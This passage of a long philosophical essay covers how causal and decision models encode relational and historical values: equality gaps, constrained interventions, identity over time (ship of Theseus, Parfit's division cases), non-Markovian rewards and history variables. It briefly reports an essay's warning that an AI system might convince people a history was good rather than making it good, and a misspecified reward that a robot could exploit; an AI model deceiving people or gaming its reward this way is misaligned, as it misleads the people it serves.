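By Clara's own standards, reducing the gap can make things worse or much better, depending on the method. The same is true for any weight between 0 and 1 on the gap, because taking a euro from Anna then does more harm than the extra equality does good. Someone who cared only about the gap would be indifferent between the three methods, so the instruction would be complete for her. But few people who value equality care only about the gap. Many see a serious objection to any theory of equality which implies that making one person poorer and nobody richer is good in any way.

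Dong points out that if we remove the ambiguity by holding one component constant, we are no longer intervening on the aggregate but on the other component. If we fix HDL, an intervention on total cholesterol is simply an intervention on LDL. Likewise, if we fix Ben's savings at 4, "set the gap to 2" just means "set Anna's savings to 6". Dong recommends replacing an aggregate with its components when its realisations differ too much to tolerate. But he doesn't think finer variables are always better, because coarse ones are often easier to measure and can reveal patterns that hold across many cases.

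### Causal models with constraints

Clara may want to keep all three variables, perhaps because she thinks in terms of the gap but can only act on people's savings. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, extend the standard framework to allow this. Their models have three parts:

- a list of variables, with the values each can take;
- a set of equations, which need not include one for every endogenous variable;
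- a set of permitted states, which represents the constraints.

A state is a solution of the model if it satisfies all the equations and is permitted. For Anna and Ben, the equations are A = a and B = b, where a and b are outside factors that fix each person's savings. The permitted states are those in which D = A − B. The gap, D, needs no equation because this constraint determines it. An intervention that sets A to 7 then correctly lowers the gap from 6 to 3.

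Setting D to 2 does not work yet. The equations still give A = 10 and B = 4, and no permitted state combines these with a gap of 2. Under the formal rules, a statement about what would happen after an intervention is true if it holds in every solution. Since there are none here, every such statement is true, including both that Ben would be rich if the gap were 2 and that he would be poor.

Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that disconnects a variable. Disconnecting A deletes its equation without putting a constant in its place, so A can take any value the constraints allow. Their example is a model with temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The weather fixes the Celsius reading at 35, and a vulnerable patient suffers heatstroke at 40 or above. Setting the Fahrenheit reading to 104 gives no solution, because the Celsius equation still sets the Celsius reading to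 35. If we disconnect the Celsius variable first, its value becomes 40 and the patient has heatstroke.

In Clara's model, the possible interventions are as follows.

| Disconnect | Then set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | D to 2 | No solution |
| A | D to 2 | A = 6, B = 4 |
| B | D to 2 | A = 10, B = 8 |
| A and B | D to 2 | Every pair of amounts with a difference of 2 |

The last row is an ambiguous manipulation in Spirtes and Scheines's sense. The two rows above it are unambiguous and correspond to levelling down and levelling up.

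The transfer from Anna to Ben is missing from the table, although it is one of the solutions in the last row. To single it out, we need another variable, the total T = A + B, and the equation T = a + b. If we now disconnect A and B and set D to 2, the total stays at 14 and the only solution is A = 8 and B = 6. Beckers and colleagues use the same method for a point on a plane. They describe its position both by horizontal and vertical coordinates and by distance and angle from the origin, and each of the four variables has an equation that keeps it at its original value. Changing the horizontal coordinate moves the point sideways, along a line through the origin or around a circle, depending on which two of the other variables we disconnect. The drawback of adding T is that levelling down then requires disconnecting T as well as A, because the total has to fall.

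Clara can use the framework to say precisely "reduce the gap and leave Ben alone", but the framework doesn't determine whether she means this or "reduce the gap and leave the total alone". One of the paper's axioms shows why. A statement holds after disconnecting A exactly when it holds for every value to which one could set A. When the variables have finitely many values, we can therefore replace disconnecting A with a long list of ordinary interventions. The new operation is convenient notation, but it contains no information about anybody's purposes. Beckers and colleagues also say that it would be useful to understand more systematically which interventions are meaningful.

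The agent's intention may not settle the question. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, consider the hours somebody spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. If she exercises more and works less, we might call this an intervention on exercise because she had exercise in mind. They find it problematic to define intervention by speculating about motives, since people often don't understand their own. The gap between Anna and Ben gives another reason for doubt. A tax collector who wants to reduce inequality and a burglar who wants money could each take 4 from Anna. In both cases Anna has 6 and Ben has 4, so a theory of what happens to them next should treat the two acts alike unless people respond to the motive itself.

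### One rule for every pair

A group of twenty people has 190 gaps, one for each pair. Writing a separate equation for each gap would be tedious and would obscure that all the equations have the same form.

In a relational causal model, the modeller writes each dependence once, as a general rule. Maier and colleagues introduced these models in 2010, and *Lifted Representation of Relational Causal Models Revisited* (Lee and Honavar, 2015) describes them. A schema lists the kinds of things in the domain, such as employees and products, along with their attributes and possible relationships. A skeleton lists the individuals and how they are related. One rule might be that a product's success depends on the competence of the employees who develop it. Applying the rules to the skeleton produces a ground graph, an ordinary causal model with a variable for each attribute of each individual. If Quinn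 and Roger develop a laptop, the ground graph has an arrow from each one's competence to the laptop's success. If a third developer joins them, the same rule adds a third arrow.

This is a natural way to state many relational concerns, such as "how resentful people are depends on their neighbours' savings". It is less suitable for someone who values the relationships themselves. The rules determine attributes within a given skeleton, so who is related to whom is an input to the model, with no equation to explain it. To represent Anna and Ben becoming friends, the modeller must either supply a new skeleton, which is not an intervention in the usual sense, or give every pair of people a yes-or-no attribute for friendship.

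General rules also make computation easier when individuals are interchangeable, and methods that use this are called lifted inference. *Lifted Causal Inference in Relational Domains* (Luttermann, Hartwig and colleagues, 2024) discusses a company whose revenue depends on how many of its employees are competent, but not on which ones. With twenty employees, each competent or not, there are 1,048,576 (2²⁰) combinations but only 21 possible numbers of competent employees. In tests with 8 to 4,096 employees, the time taken to calculate a single intervention's effect grew exponentially with the number of employees for the two methods that treated everybody separately, but not for the lifted method.

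An intervention on a named individual partly breaks the symmetry. If the company sends Bob on a training course, he is no longer interchangeable with Alice, Dave and Eve. Luttermann and colleagues' algorithm splits him off and still treats the other three as a group. Sending fifty employees on the course also takes only one split, because those fifty remain interchangeable with each other.

A value can break the symmetry in the same way. A hospital manager who wants as many patients as possible to arrive needs only a count of arrivals. Because of her promise, Anna needs a count of the other patients and a separate variable for whether Ben arrives. With twenty patients, this only raises the number of cases from 21 to 40. But if a utility function gives every patient a different weight, no two are interchangeable and all 1,048,576 combinations of arrivals may matter.

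The loss comes from caring about particular individuals, not from caring about relations. Suppose twenty drivers have each promised a lift to a different patient, and someone thinks they should all keep their promises. This value is relational, but it treats the twenty pairs alike, so it depends only on how many promises are kept, which again has 21 possibilities. Clara's concern for equality is just as impartial, since her score stays the same if Anna and Ben swap savings. If she minded only when Anna had more than Ben, a swap could change her score, and the symmetry would be lost.

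Lifted methods have another limitation, which applies even when nobody is singled out. Researchers would like to determine from the general rules alone, for every possible skeleton at once, whether two attributes are conditionally independent. Two attributes are conditionally independent if, once we know certain other facts, we learn nothing about one from the other. The standard tool for this was the abstract ground graph, a single graph meant to represent every ground graph the rules could produce. Lee and Honavar showed that the original definition did not represent all of them correctly, and they revised it. They then proved with a counterexample that even the revised graph misses some independences, because it can show a connection between two attributes that does not exist in any skeleton.

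The difficulty arises because two descriptions may refer to the same individual. "Anna's landlord" and "Ben's employer" could be one person or two, so the abstract graph has to allow for both. In the counterexample, each link in the apparent connection is possible in some arrangement of individuals, but no single arrangement contains all the links. This shouldn't cause much harm in practice, because the error is to suspect a dependence that isn't there. Lee and Honavar also show that the revised graph keeps enough of the right structure for researchers to use data to learn which attributes directly affect which others, and the direction of some of the arrows. Still, it is a problem for anyone who hopes to handle relational values entirely through general roles such as "landlord" and "friend", because some questions depend on who fills those roles.

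### How far relational values pass the manipulability test

Equality passes the test as long as A and B remain in the model. Clara never has to intervene on the gap directly, because she can consider a tax, a gift or a transfer, each of which changes somebody's savings, and the constraint then determines the new gap. Only the variables she acts through have to be independently settable, not every input to her utility function. Her score also makes clear which method she prefers, because it ranks giving Ben money from elsewhere above a transfer, and a transfer above destroying Anna's savings.

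The test becomes hard to pass when someone drops A and B to save space, or tells an official only to "get the gap down to 2". The official could then produce a score anywhere from 9 to 17 using just the three methods in the table, and far lower if he impoverished both parties. Economy and manipulability therefore conflict here. Because Clara cares how the gap changes, she must either keep the amounts or say in the instruction what should stay the same.

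Relations that are separate facts, such as Anna's promise to Ben, are more independent, since we can imagine the promise being present or absent whatever their savings are. But the promise could end in several ways. Ben could release Anna, or both of them could forget about it. Most people would say that she owes him nothing if he released her, but that she has still broken her word if they both forgot and she doesn't turn up. A single variable for "Anna is bound by a promise" would hide this difference, just as total cholesterol hides the difference between HDL and LDL. We could replace it with two variables, one for whether she promised and one for whether he released her. The second is easy to manipulate, since Ben can release her whenever he likes. But once she has promised, nothing that anyone does now can set the first to "no".

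## Adding identity links

On Monday Anna promises Ben a lift, and on Tuesday she drives a man to the hospital. She has kept her promise only if he is the man she spoke to on Monday. Such facts are assumed in the models of relations discussed so far, because every individual in them has a name. But something has to keep each name attached to the right individual over time.

A modeller can encode identity by giving each individual a permanent label, such as "Ben" or "ring A", and recording which thing has that label at every moment. Another way is to add identity links, variables that record which thing at a later moment continues which thing at an earlier one.

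### Why labels need links

Suppose that on Monday the mother's ring is in the left drawer and the shop-bought ring is in the right, and the modeller labels them A and B. On Tuesday each drawer again holds one ring, and both rings look as they did on Monday. If the modeller gives label A to whatever is in the left drawer, A labels the drawer, not the ring, and it will be on the wrong ring once somebody swaps the rings.

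To keep A on the mother's ring, the model needs a rule for moving the label. Let h(t) be 1 if her ring is in the left drawer on day t, and 0 if it is in the right. Let s(t) be 1 if somebody has swapped the rings since the day before, and 0 if nobody has. Then

h(t) = h(t − 1) if s(t) = 0, and h(t) = 1 − h(t − 1) if s(t) = 1.

If the ring starts on the left, it is on the right after three swaps and on the left again after four. The variable s is an identity link. When s is 0, each ring is the one that was in the same drawer before, and when s is 1, each ring is the one that was in the other drawer. Without s, the model cannot determine where label A belongs.

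*How path dependent are human values*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes variables of this general type, each of which depends on its own previous value and the present state of the world. The present state therefore has to include movements, since a snapshot of the drawers can't reveal a swap. In the essay's example, somebody clones a person perfectly and then removes the original. The world might end up in exactly the state it would have been in anyway, but people with different beliefs about how it got there could disagree about who is now in it.

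Labels and links contain almost the same information. We can calculate every later label from the starting labels and all the links, and we can work out the links from the labels at every moment. Labels add only the starting assignment, which we can't work out from the links because exchanging the names A and B throughout the model would leave every link the same.

Identity links don't always have to track every object. With ten rings in ten drawers, there are 3,628,800 ways to match Tuesday's rings to Monday's. But if the owner treasures only one ring, a variable with ten values is enough, one for each drawer that ring could be in.

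### What links must satisfy

Identity here means numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit distinguishes this from exact similarity using two white billiard balls. The balls are exactly alike, but there are two of them. If he paints one red, it is still the same ball, though it is no longer exactly like its earlier self.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) lists the formal properties of identity. Everything is identical to itself. If a is identical to b, then b is identical to a, and if b is also identical to c, then a is identical to c. The last two properties follow from Leibniz's Law, the principle that if a and b are identical, every property of one is a property of the other. For links between earlier and later things, this gives three conditions:

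- a thing has at most one continuer at any later moment;
- a thing continues at most one thing from any earlier moment;
- links chain together, so that if Tuesday's ring continues Monday's and Wednesday's continues Tuesday's, then Wednesday's continues Monday's.

If two rings on Wednesday both continued Monday's ring, each would be identical to it and therefore to the other, so there would be only one ring.

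Plausible rules can break these conditions. For example, a rule might link any two ships that share more than half their planks. If a ship has 100 planks and its crew replaces one original plank every year, the ship at launch and the ship in year 40 share 60 planks, as do the ships in years 40 and 80. But the ship at launch and the ship in year 80 share only 20, so the rule doesn't link them, even though it links both to the ship in year 40. If we link them anyway through the chain, a ship with no original planks can still count as the original. If we instead compare every later ship with the one at launch, the ship stops being the original in year 50.

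### The ship of Theseus

In the ancient version of this puzzle, the Athenians gradually replace every plank of Theseus's ship. Thomas Hobbes added that somebody might keep the old planks and reassemble them in their original arrangement. The repaired ship and the rebuilt one each have some claim to be the original, but they cannot both be Theseus's ship because they are different ships.

Three rules for drawing the link give different answers.

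- Same matter: a later ship is the original if it contains more than half of the planks from the launch.
- Unbroken form: a later ship is the original if a continuous series of working ships connects the two, each differing only slightly from the one before.
- Closest continuer: a later ship is the original if it is close enough to it and closer than anything else is.

Robert Nozick proposed the closest-continuer rule in 1981. *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (Barrette, 2008) explains that a later thing continues an earlier one only if its properties grow out of the earlier thing's properties, so a ship that happened to look the same would not qualify. Closeness is a weighted combination of several dimensions. *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (Cooper, 2008) suggests that matter and functional structure arguably have equal weight for a ship. If we score each from 0 to 1, the repaired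 ship gets 0 for matter and 1 for continuity of form, the rebuilt ship gets the reverse, and both average ½. Neither ship is closer, so under this rule neither is the original.

Suppose Athens has room to preserve one ship, and the city's utility is 100 if that ship is Theseus's and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a score of ½ counts as close enough to being Theseus's ship.

| What Athens preserves | Same matter | Unbroken form | Closest continuer |
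|---|---|---|---|
| The ship with one new plank | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The fully repaired ship, after the old planks have burned | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The fully repaired ship, when the rebuilt ship also exists | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The rebuilt ship | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The rules give the same answer for minor repairs, and would do so for a ring moved from one drawer to another, so a modeller who tested them only on such cases would have no reason to prefer one. Their answers differ once both ships exist. The city should then preserve the repaired ship under one rule and the rebuilt ship under another, and under the third it has no reason to care.

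In the closest-continuer column, the repaired ship is worth 100 if the old planks burn and nothing if a carpenter rebuilds them into a ship, although the repaired ship is the same in both cases. Athens would therefore have a strong reason to burn Theseus's planks before anyone could rebuild them. This is a serious objection to using the rule for a city that cares about its relics, though a modeller could avoid it by giving the planks some value of their own.

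Changing the weights gives other verdicts. In *Hobbes' Ship of Theseus*, Lundgren (2025) argues from intuitions about everyday objects that the ship rebuilt from the old parts is the original. But he also thinks that if the old parts are destroyed, the repaired ship is the original, as long as none of those parts was too significant. A closest-continuer rule gives both verdicts if matter has a weight of 0.6, form has a weight of 0.4, and a score of 0.4 is close enough.

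The verdict also depends on which ships we compare. The two later ships tie when we compare both with the ship at launch. If we instead compare each year's ship with the next year's, the ship at sea keeps 99 of the previous year's 100 planks, while the pile on shore has gained only one of them. The ship at sea is the closer continuer every year, so chaining the yearly links identifies it with the original ship. A model that updates its links one step at a time, like the model of the rings, would therefore never produce the tie.

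One could also avoid choosing a single ship as the original. Peter Geach denied that there is a single relation of identity. On his view, we have to ask whether a is the same ship as b, or the same collection of planks. Some philosophers who accept this say that the repaired ship is the same ship as the original and the rebuilt ship is the same collection of planks. A model can represent this with two sets of links and let the utility function use either or both. In *A Situationalist Solution to the Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Pickup instead makes truth relative to a situation. In a situation that contains only one of the two later ships, that ship is Theseus's. This fits how people reason about each ship separately, but the city has to consider both at once because it is choosing between them.

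### A person who divides

Having two sets of links doesn't help when both candidates have the same claim. In one of Parfit's examples, surgeons destroy half of your brain and transplant the other half into a body just like yours. People have survived with half a brain, so if each half could support a normal mental life, it seems you would survive this too. Now suppose the surgeons transplant both halves, into two different bodies. Two people wake up, each with your character, your memories and half your brain. Parfit's earlier essay *Personal Identity* lists three possible answers to what happened to you: you don't survive, you survive as one of the two, or you survive as both.

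The two people are equally close to you on every dimension, so they tie however the dimensions are weighted. Under the closest-continuer rule, you then have no continuer and the link variable is empty. If you cared only about being identical to someone alive tomorrow, you should want the surgeons to destroy half your brain, so that only one continuer would remain.

Nozick disagreed that this would be as bad as death. According to Cooper, he thought you could see both people through "Platonic glasses", as the best available realisation of your own continued existence, and care about them as you care about yourself. Parfit replied that this might be practically rational, because it is comforting, but is theoretically irrational, because it treats the world as if it were the way you would like it to be. Cooper defends Nozick by appealing to Nozick's later view that what a belief symbolises can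 help make it rational. If you do care about both people in that way, your utility function has to give them weight even though the identity link is empty, so the modeller doesn't need to settle whether caring in that way is rational.

Nozick's theory has another complication, because Barrette explains that it measures closeness for a person along the dimensions that person cares about. The rule for drawing the link therefore already includes some of the person's values, which is a problem for the choice of encoding.

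David Lewis keeps the one-to-one condition by holding that there were always two people, who shared a body and a mental life until the operation. The modeller gives the patient two labels from birth, and each label then has exactly one continuer. But the number of labels on the patient today then depends on what surgeons do next year, which is awkward for a model that calculates each moment from the ones before. Stage theorists, who hold that words like "person" refer to momentary stages, allow one person now to stand in the relevant relation to two people later. This gives the right number of people before the operation, but the links no longer have the logical properties of identity.

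### Are names basic?

All three rules for the ship calculate identity from facts about which planks went where and whether the ship kept its form. If a rule of this kind is always correct, identity adds nothing to a full account of the past, and the modeller can replace labels with a calculation. This would support the reductionist reply, because the only new variables would be for ordinary facts about history.

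In *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, Adams (1979) argues that facts about which individual is which go beyond purely qualitative facts. He calls the property of being a certain individual a thisness, and a purely qualitative property a suchness. Being a homeowner is a suchness, but owning the house at 1011 Rose Avenue in Ann Arbor is not, because it involves that particular house. In *Actualism and Thisness* (1981), he calls thisnesses primitive, meaning that they are distinct in principle from all purely qualitative properties.

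His argument starts by trying to show that two things could share all their qualities.

1. Suppose two people have exactly similar lives until they are 27, when one dreams of a dragon with ten horns and the other of a dragon with seven.
2. They were already two people at 22, and whether they were two cannot have depended on dreams they hadn't had yet.
3. So they would still have been two people if both had dreamed of seven horns and nothing else had ever distinguished them.

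A simpler example, which Adams takes from Max Black, is a universe that contains only two exactly similar iron globes. Adams calls them Castor and Pollux and imagines two ways their universe could continue. In one, Castor ceases to exist at a certain time and Pollux goes on forever. In the other, Pollux ceases to exist and Castor goes on. No qualitative description distinguishes these possibilities, since in each, one of two exactly similar globes disappears. But to someone living on Castor, the difference is between being annihilated and having somebody else annihilated instead.

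A utility function whose inputs are all qualitative must give both possibilities the same utility. To represent the preference of the person on Castor, the model needs a variable for whether Castor still exists, where "Castor" is a name that no description can replace. The model can then capture the value, but only by including a bare fact about identity among its inputs. Philosophers who think the world is purely qualitative, as Leibniz did, would say that Adams has described one possibility twice. The person on Castor would find this hard to believe, but their intuition is about a very strange universe, and strongly wanting there to be two possibilities doesn't show that there are.

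Real objects rarely raise the problem. Adams sees no reason to think that any two actual things share all their qualities, including their relations to other things. One of the rings was nearer the window on Monday, and a record of its movements will show where it is now. Bare identity would matter to the owner only when she compares whole alternative pasts. Suppose a jeweller made two matching rings and the owner's mother chose one. If she had chosen the other, it would have had exactly the same history as this one. An owner who would regret that choice needs a name for the ring among her variables, but it is hard to imagine that many would regret it.

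Love for a person may be different. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2007), in *Love, Value and Supervenience*, distinguishes two roles that someone's properties can play in our attitudes. When we admire a woman for her courage, her courage justifies the admiration, but when we love her, her properties may only identify whom we love. He notes that a shared past can identify a single individual, such as the person who "shared the past with me, gave birth to my children". A model could use such facts to find the right person and then attach the value to her. This is almost as convenient for the modeller as valuing the facts themselves, since both need the same history variables. The two approaches differ only if the description fits someone else, as it would if an exact counterpart had lived the same life in her place. Rønnow-Rasmussen also considers whether value could supervene on the person herself and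 not on any of her properties. He sees no immediate objection, though he admits that the idea may be hard to accept.

### If identity is not what matters

Parfit offers a way to avoid much of this. He thinks that a person's identity over time just consists in physical and psychological continuity. If we know that several trees are growing together on a hill, we learn nothing more about the hill by being told that they form a copse. Likewise, once we know all the facts about continuity, whether a future person will be you is a question about how to use words. In some cases it has no answer. If surgeons replaced 50% of your cells with exact duplicates in one operation, he thinks it might be neither true nor false that the resulting person was you, but a yes-or-no identity link would still have to take a value.

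Parfit concludes that identity isn't what matters, and he supports this by comparing two operations. In both, surgeons replace all your defective brain cells with healthy duplicates. In the first, they work in a hundred stages, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting its replacement. In the second, they remove all the old parts before inserting any new ones. If your survival requires the same brain to continue, as a ship can continue through gradual repairs, you survive the first operation and die in the second. But the patient who wakes up has the same new cells either way, and only the order of the surgeons' work differs. Parfit finds it incredible that this difference could matter in itself. If it doesn't, then neither does the loss of identity, which consists in that difference.

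Mark Johnston objected that, if everything consists in the movements of particles and these don't matter in themselves, this style of argument would show that nothing matters. Parfit replied that he had a closer connection in mind. Someone who knew the facts about continuity and understood the word "person" could work out who was who, but nobody could work out whether a patient was in pain just from knowing English and how the particles moved.

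The case of division provides a separate argument, which Parfit (1993) gives in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*. Your relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in survival, because it is intrinsically the same as your relation to the one survivor when surgeons destroy the other half of your brain. But you cannot be identical to two people, so this relation isn't identity, and identity is not what matters. Lewis held that identity and mental continuity could both be what matters, but Parfit maintains in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that they cannot. Parfit's target was the view that, when you ask whether you will survive until a certain date, what matters is whether anybody living on that date will be you. Gustafsson (2017) argues in *The unimportance of being any future person* that the case of division doesn't refute this view as it stands, and develops a version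 that does.

If Parfit is right, the modeller can drop the requirement that each thing has only one continuer. The model would replace the yes-or-no link with a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly each later person continues each earlier one, and it wouldn't matter if two people continued you equally. We could still follow these links forwards, from you to each of the two people and on to their later lives, but we couldn't connect the two people to each other by going back through you. Parfit therefore describes psychological continuity as transitive in only one direction in time.

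The modeller still has to decide how to count branches. Suppose the utility is 1 if one person wakes up who is fully continuous with you. If two such people wake up, a strict identity link gives 0, taking the strongest link gives 1, and adding the links gives 2. Parfit's claim that nothing is lost in division rules out 0 but is compatible with both 1 and 2.

Some attachments to objects work this way. Suppose two sisters have their mother's ring melted down and cast as two new rings, one for each. Neither is the old ring, and a strict link would make both worthless as heirlooms, but each sister may treasure hers because its gold came from their mother's ring. Other attachments don't work this way, since a rare stamp loses value when another turns up. So we can't assume that what matters about a thing is independent of its rivals. The argument from division depends on that assumption about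 persons. Parfit's conclusion is also about what it is rational to care about. If someone has read him and still wants strict identity, the model should represent that value.

### Variables that follow adopted rules

Readers of *How path dependent are human values* suggested a distinction that helps explain why identity is so hard to encode. Many useful variables summarise causes. "Heat", for example, summarises the motions of many molecules, whose individual directions don't affect anything we want to predict. A person is partly this kind of summary, because someone's states over a lifetime have broadly similar effects. Other variables follow rules that people have adopted, often to coordinate. For example, who rightfully owns a house depends on a chain of purchases, gifts and inheritances, and the rules for updating ownership would give an answer even if everyone had been deceived about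 that chain.

A rule-following variable need not have any effects of its own. In the earlier example, a farmer's grandfather forged the deed to his field. If we could change who rightfully owned the field while leaving every document, memory and belief as it was, the crops and the neighbours' behaviour would stay the same. The forgery and people's opinions about it have effects, but rightful ownership itself has none. The essay therefore warns that an AI system with no concept of the right kind of past might find it simpler to convince people that the history was good than to make it good.

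Personal identity seems to belong to both groups. We expect Ben to remember Monday's conversation because his brain has kept the memory, and we would expect the same of an exact replica. The rules for promises determine whether Anna owes the replica a lift. We usually don't notice the difference because the person with Ben's memories is also the person who has his claims under those rules. If Ben divided into two people, both would remember the promise, and the existing rules might not determine which of them Anna had to drive.

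People can settle such cases by extending the rules. A port could decree that a ship's registration stays with its keel, which would settle who owned Theseus's ship even though nobody had discovered anything new about the planks. Parfit would call this a decision about words, but it can matter a great deal to the ship's owner because other people have agreed to act on it.

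## Adding variables for history and keeping their number down

Rightful ownership of a field can depend on a long chain of transfers, but a model does not need to store them all. Suppose a neighbour thinks a title is good if the first owner acquired the field fairly and nobody has taken it by force or fraud since. One yes-or-no variable can record whether she would consider the title good, however many times the field changes hands. It starts at "yes" if the first acquisition was fair, changes to "no" the first time someone takes the field by force or fraud, and stays at "no" after that.

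This is a history variable because it records something about the past without altering what happens next. It also passes the test of economy, unlike a record of the world's whole history.

### Turning a condition on the past into a variable

Researchers who plan the behaviour of robots often use a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward that depends only on the present state and action. Many natural rewards don't fit this format. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) give the example of a robot that should bring coffee only after somebody has asked for it. Whether a delivery deserves a reward depends on an earlier request, which the present positions of the robot and the cup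 don't show. They let the reward depend on the whole sequence of states and actions so far, and convert the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process in three steps.

1. State the condition as a formula about sequences of events. Their logic can express patterns such as "at some point", "until" and "this, repeated any number of times". Each formula comes with a number, which is the reward for satisfying it.
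2. Translate the formula into a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that takes in events one at a time. Its next internal state depends only on its present one and the latest event. Some internal states count as accepting, and the automaton is in one of these exactly when the events so far satisfy the formula.
3. Pair the automaton's state with the state of the world. The world changes as it did before, the automaton updates alongside it, and the reward now depends only on the present pair and the action.

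Three internal states are enough to reward the robot whenever it brings coffee that somebody is waiting for, if at most one event happens at each step.

| Present internal state | After a step with no event | After a request | After a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | Waiting | Idle |
| Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Served (reward) |
| Served | Idle | Waiting | Idle |

If the robot brings a coffee, receives a request and then brings two more coffees, the automaton goes through Idle, Waiting, Served and Idle. Only the second coffee earns a reward. If the world has 100 states, the paired model has at most 300, however long the robot works. We could drop "Served" by attaching the reward to the change from Waiting to Idle, which leaves one yes-or-no variable for whether a request is outstanding.

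Brafman and colleagues prove that the paired model is equivalent to the original. It has the same actions with the same probabilities, every sequence of events earns the same rewards, and the best way to act in the paired model is also best in the original. The paired model therefore represents the condition exactly as it was written.

It is easy to write down the wrong condition. An older proposal they describe rewards the robot if a request occurred earlier and it now has coffee. Read literally, this condition could let a robot that receives one request collect rewards for every cup it brings from then on. Their own formula requires coffee to follow every request. A sequence with no requests satisfies this automatically, so under their rule of giving rewards after each step, the robot also earns rewards while nobody wants coffee. The automaton in the table treats two requests before a delivery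 as one. Each of these conditions has a small automaton, and the proof of equivalence applies equally to all of them.

A modeller can represent several historical values by building one automaton for each and combining their states. Ten conditions with three internal states each give up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations for each state of the world. Brafman and colleagues show that if each automaton is as small as possible, no two combinations are interchangeable, because the model's state must determine which of the ten rewards to give. But some combinations may never occur, and a program can leave those out. Adding an eleventh value requires only one more automaton and no change to the other ten.

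Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, note that one extra bit is enough to reward only the first time something happens. For a climber who wants to make the first ascent of a mountain, the bit records whether anybody has reached the top before. Thiébaux and colleagues also warn that building models with these added variables by hand can be very difficult. Software can add the variables automatically, but a smaller model generally takes more work to produce, so it is worth having only if it later saves more work than it took.

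### History variables in program verification

Programmers have used variables that record the past, sometimes called "ghost variables", since at least the 1970s. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, explain them to engineers using a toy server. A user enters whole numbers one at a time, and the server replies that each is the largest so far, the smallest so far, both or neither. For 5, 9, 2 and 7, the replies are "both", "largest", "smallest" and "neither". One description of the server stores the set of all numbers entered so far, while another stores only the smallest and the largest. Both always give the same replies, but after a million different inputs the first stores a million numbers and the second stores two.

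We can work out the smallest and largest numbers from the full set, but we can't recover the set from them. To prove that the two descriptions are equivalent, an engineer adds a history variable to the shorter description. This variable collects every input. The engineer gives it a starting value and specifies how each kind of step updates it. Its update can use any of the system's variables, but no other variable's update can use it, so the rest of the system behaves exactly as before. The hardware doesn't need to contain the extra variable.

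A record of a ring's past can follow the same rule. Adding it to the model then has no effect on where the ring goes. The owner may consult the record before deciding whether to sell the ring, but then the past affects the outcome through her choice.

*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives a more useful example, in which a system receives numbers and returns their average so far. After receiving 3 and −2, it returns ½. It can continue correctly if it remembers only that it has received two numbers with a sum of 1. If the next number is 5, the new average is (1 + 5)/3 = 2. Similarly, someone who judges a friend by how late he is on average needs to remember only the number of meetings and the total time he was late.

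*The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) proves a classic theorem about such variables. A refinement mapping translates each state of a detailed system into a state of a more abstract one, so that every step in the detailed system corresponds to a permitted step, or no change, in the abstract one. If such a mapping exists and preserves any requirements about what must eventually happen, the detailed system does only what the abstract description permits. But sometimes a correct detailed system has no such mapping, because its states leave out information that the abstract states include.

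The missing information may be about the past. For example, a device might alternately show 0 and 1, while the abstract description treats this digit as the last digit of a three-digit binary clock. The visible digit doesn't determine the other two, but a history variable that counts the steps does. The missing information can also be about the future. A device might show ten arbitrary values, choosing each as it appears, while the abstract description has the device choose all ten before showing any. Abadi and Lamport introduce a prophecy variable for such cases, which holds a guess about what the device will do later.

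They prove that if the detailed system is correct, adding a history variable and then a prophecy variable is enough to make a refinement mapping possible, under three conditions:

- Anything the detailed system can do in a finite number of steps must be the beginning of some complete run that meets all its requirements, including those about what must eventually happen.
- After any finite number of visible steps, the abstract system must have only finitely many possibilities for its hidden part.
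- If the abstract system forbids a complete run, this must be detectable from the visible part of the run together with some finite portion of the whole.

Abadi and Lamport show why they need the second condition by describing an abstract system that picks any natural number at the start and stops after at most that many steps. The detailed system counts upwards and eventually stops. The two look the same from outside, but a prophecy variable would need infinitely many possible values to predict the number, and the definition allows only finitely many for each state.

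Theorems of this kind are probably the closest thing in computer science to a proof of the reductionist reply, but they have the same weakness as the argument from supervenience. The history variable in the 1988 proof stores the complete sequence of states up to the present, so it is the whole-history variable. *Prophecy Made Simple* sketches a proof that needs weaker conditions, using a single guess about the entire run, but Lamport and Merz warn that the resulting states are "impossibly complex". They also say they never managed to use the original kind of prophecy variable on a realistic example. Engineers who want a usable record have to find it by understanding the particular system.

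Few values require prophecy variables. A daughter may treasure her last conversation with her mother because it was the last, which nobody could know at the time. If the scoring can wait until the mother dies, the model only has to store the most recent conversation, which will then be the last one. A prophecy variable is necessary only if the model must score the conversation as it happens. Brafman and colleagues delay the scoring by adding a final "stop" action, after which the robot receives the rewards for the complete sequence. They acknowledge that a reward at the end gives the robot no guidance along the way.

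### Counting the states

One objection to adding variables for history is that there are enormously many possible histories. Suppose ten rings that look alike are in ten drawers, one in each. At each of twenty steps, somebody swaps two of the rings or leaves them all alone. There are 45 pairs of rings, so there are 46 possibilities at each step and 46²⁰, or about 1.8 × 10³³, possible histories. A computer that scored a billion histories every second would need more than 10¹⁶ years to score them all.

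The number of states that the model needs depends on what the owner cares about.

| What the record must contain | States after 20 steps | States after T steps (T at least 9) | Bits needed for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every swap of every ring | About 1.8 × 10³³ | 46ᵀ | 111 |
| The present place of every ring | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 | 22 |
| The present place of her mother's ring | 10 | 10 | 4 |
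| Its present place and whether anybody has ever moved it | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Its present place and how many times somebody has moved it | 200 | 10T | 8 |
| Its place at every step | 10²⁰ | 10ᵀ | 67 |

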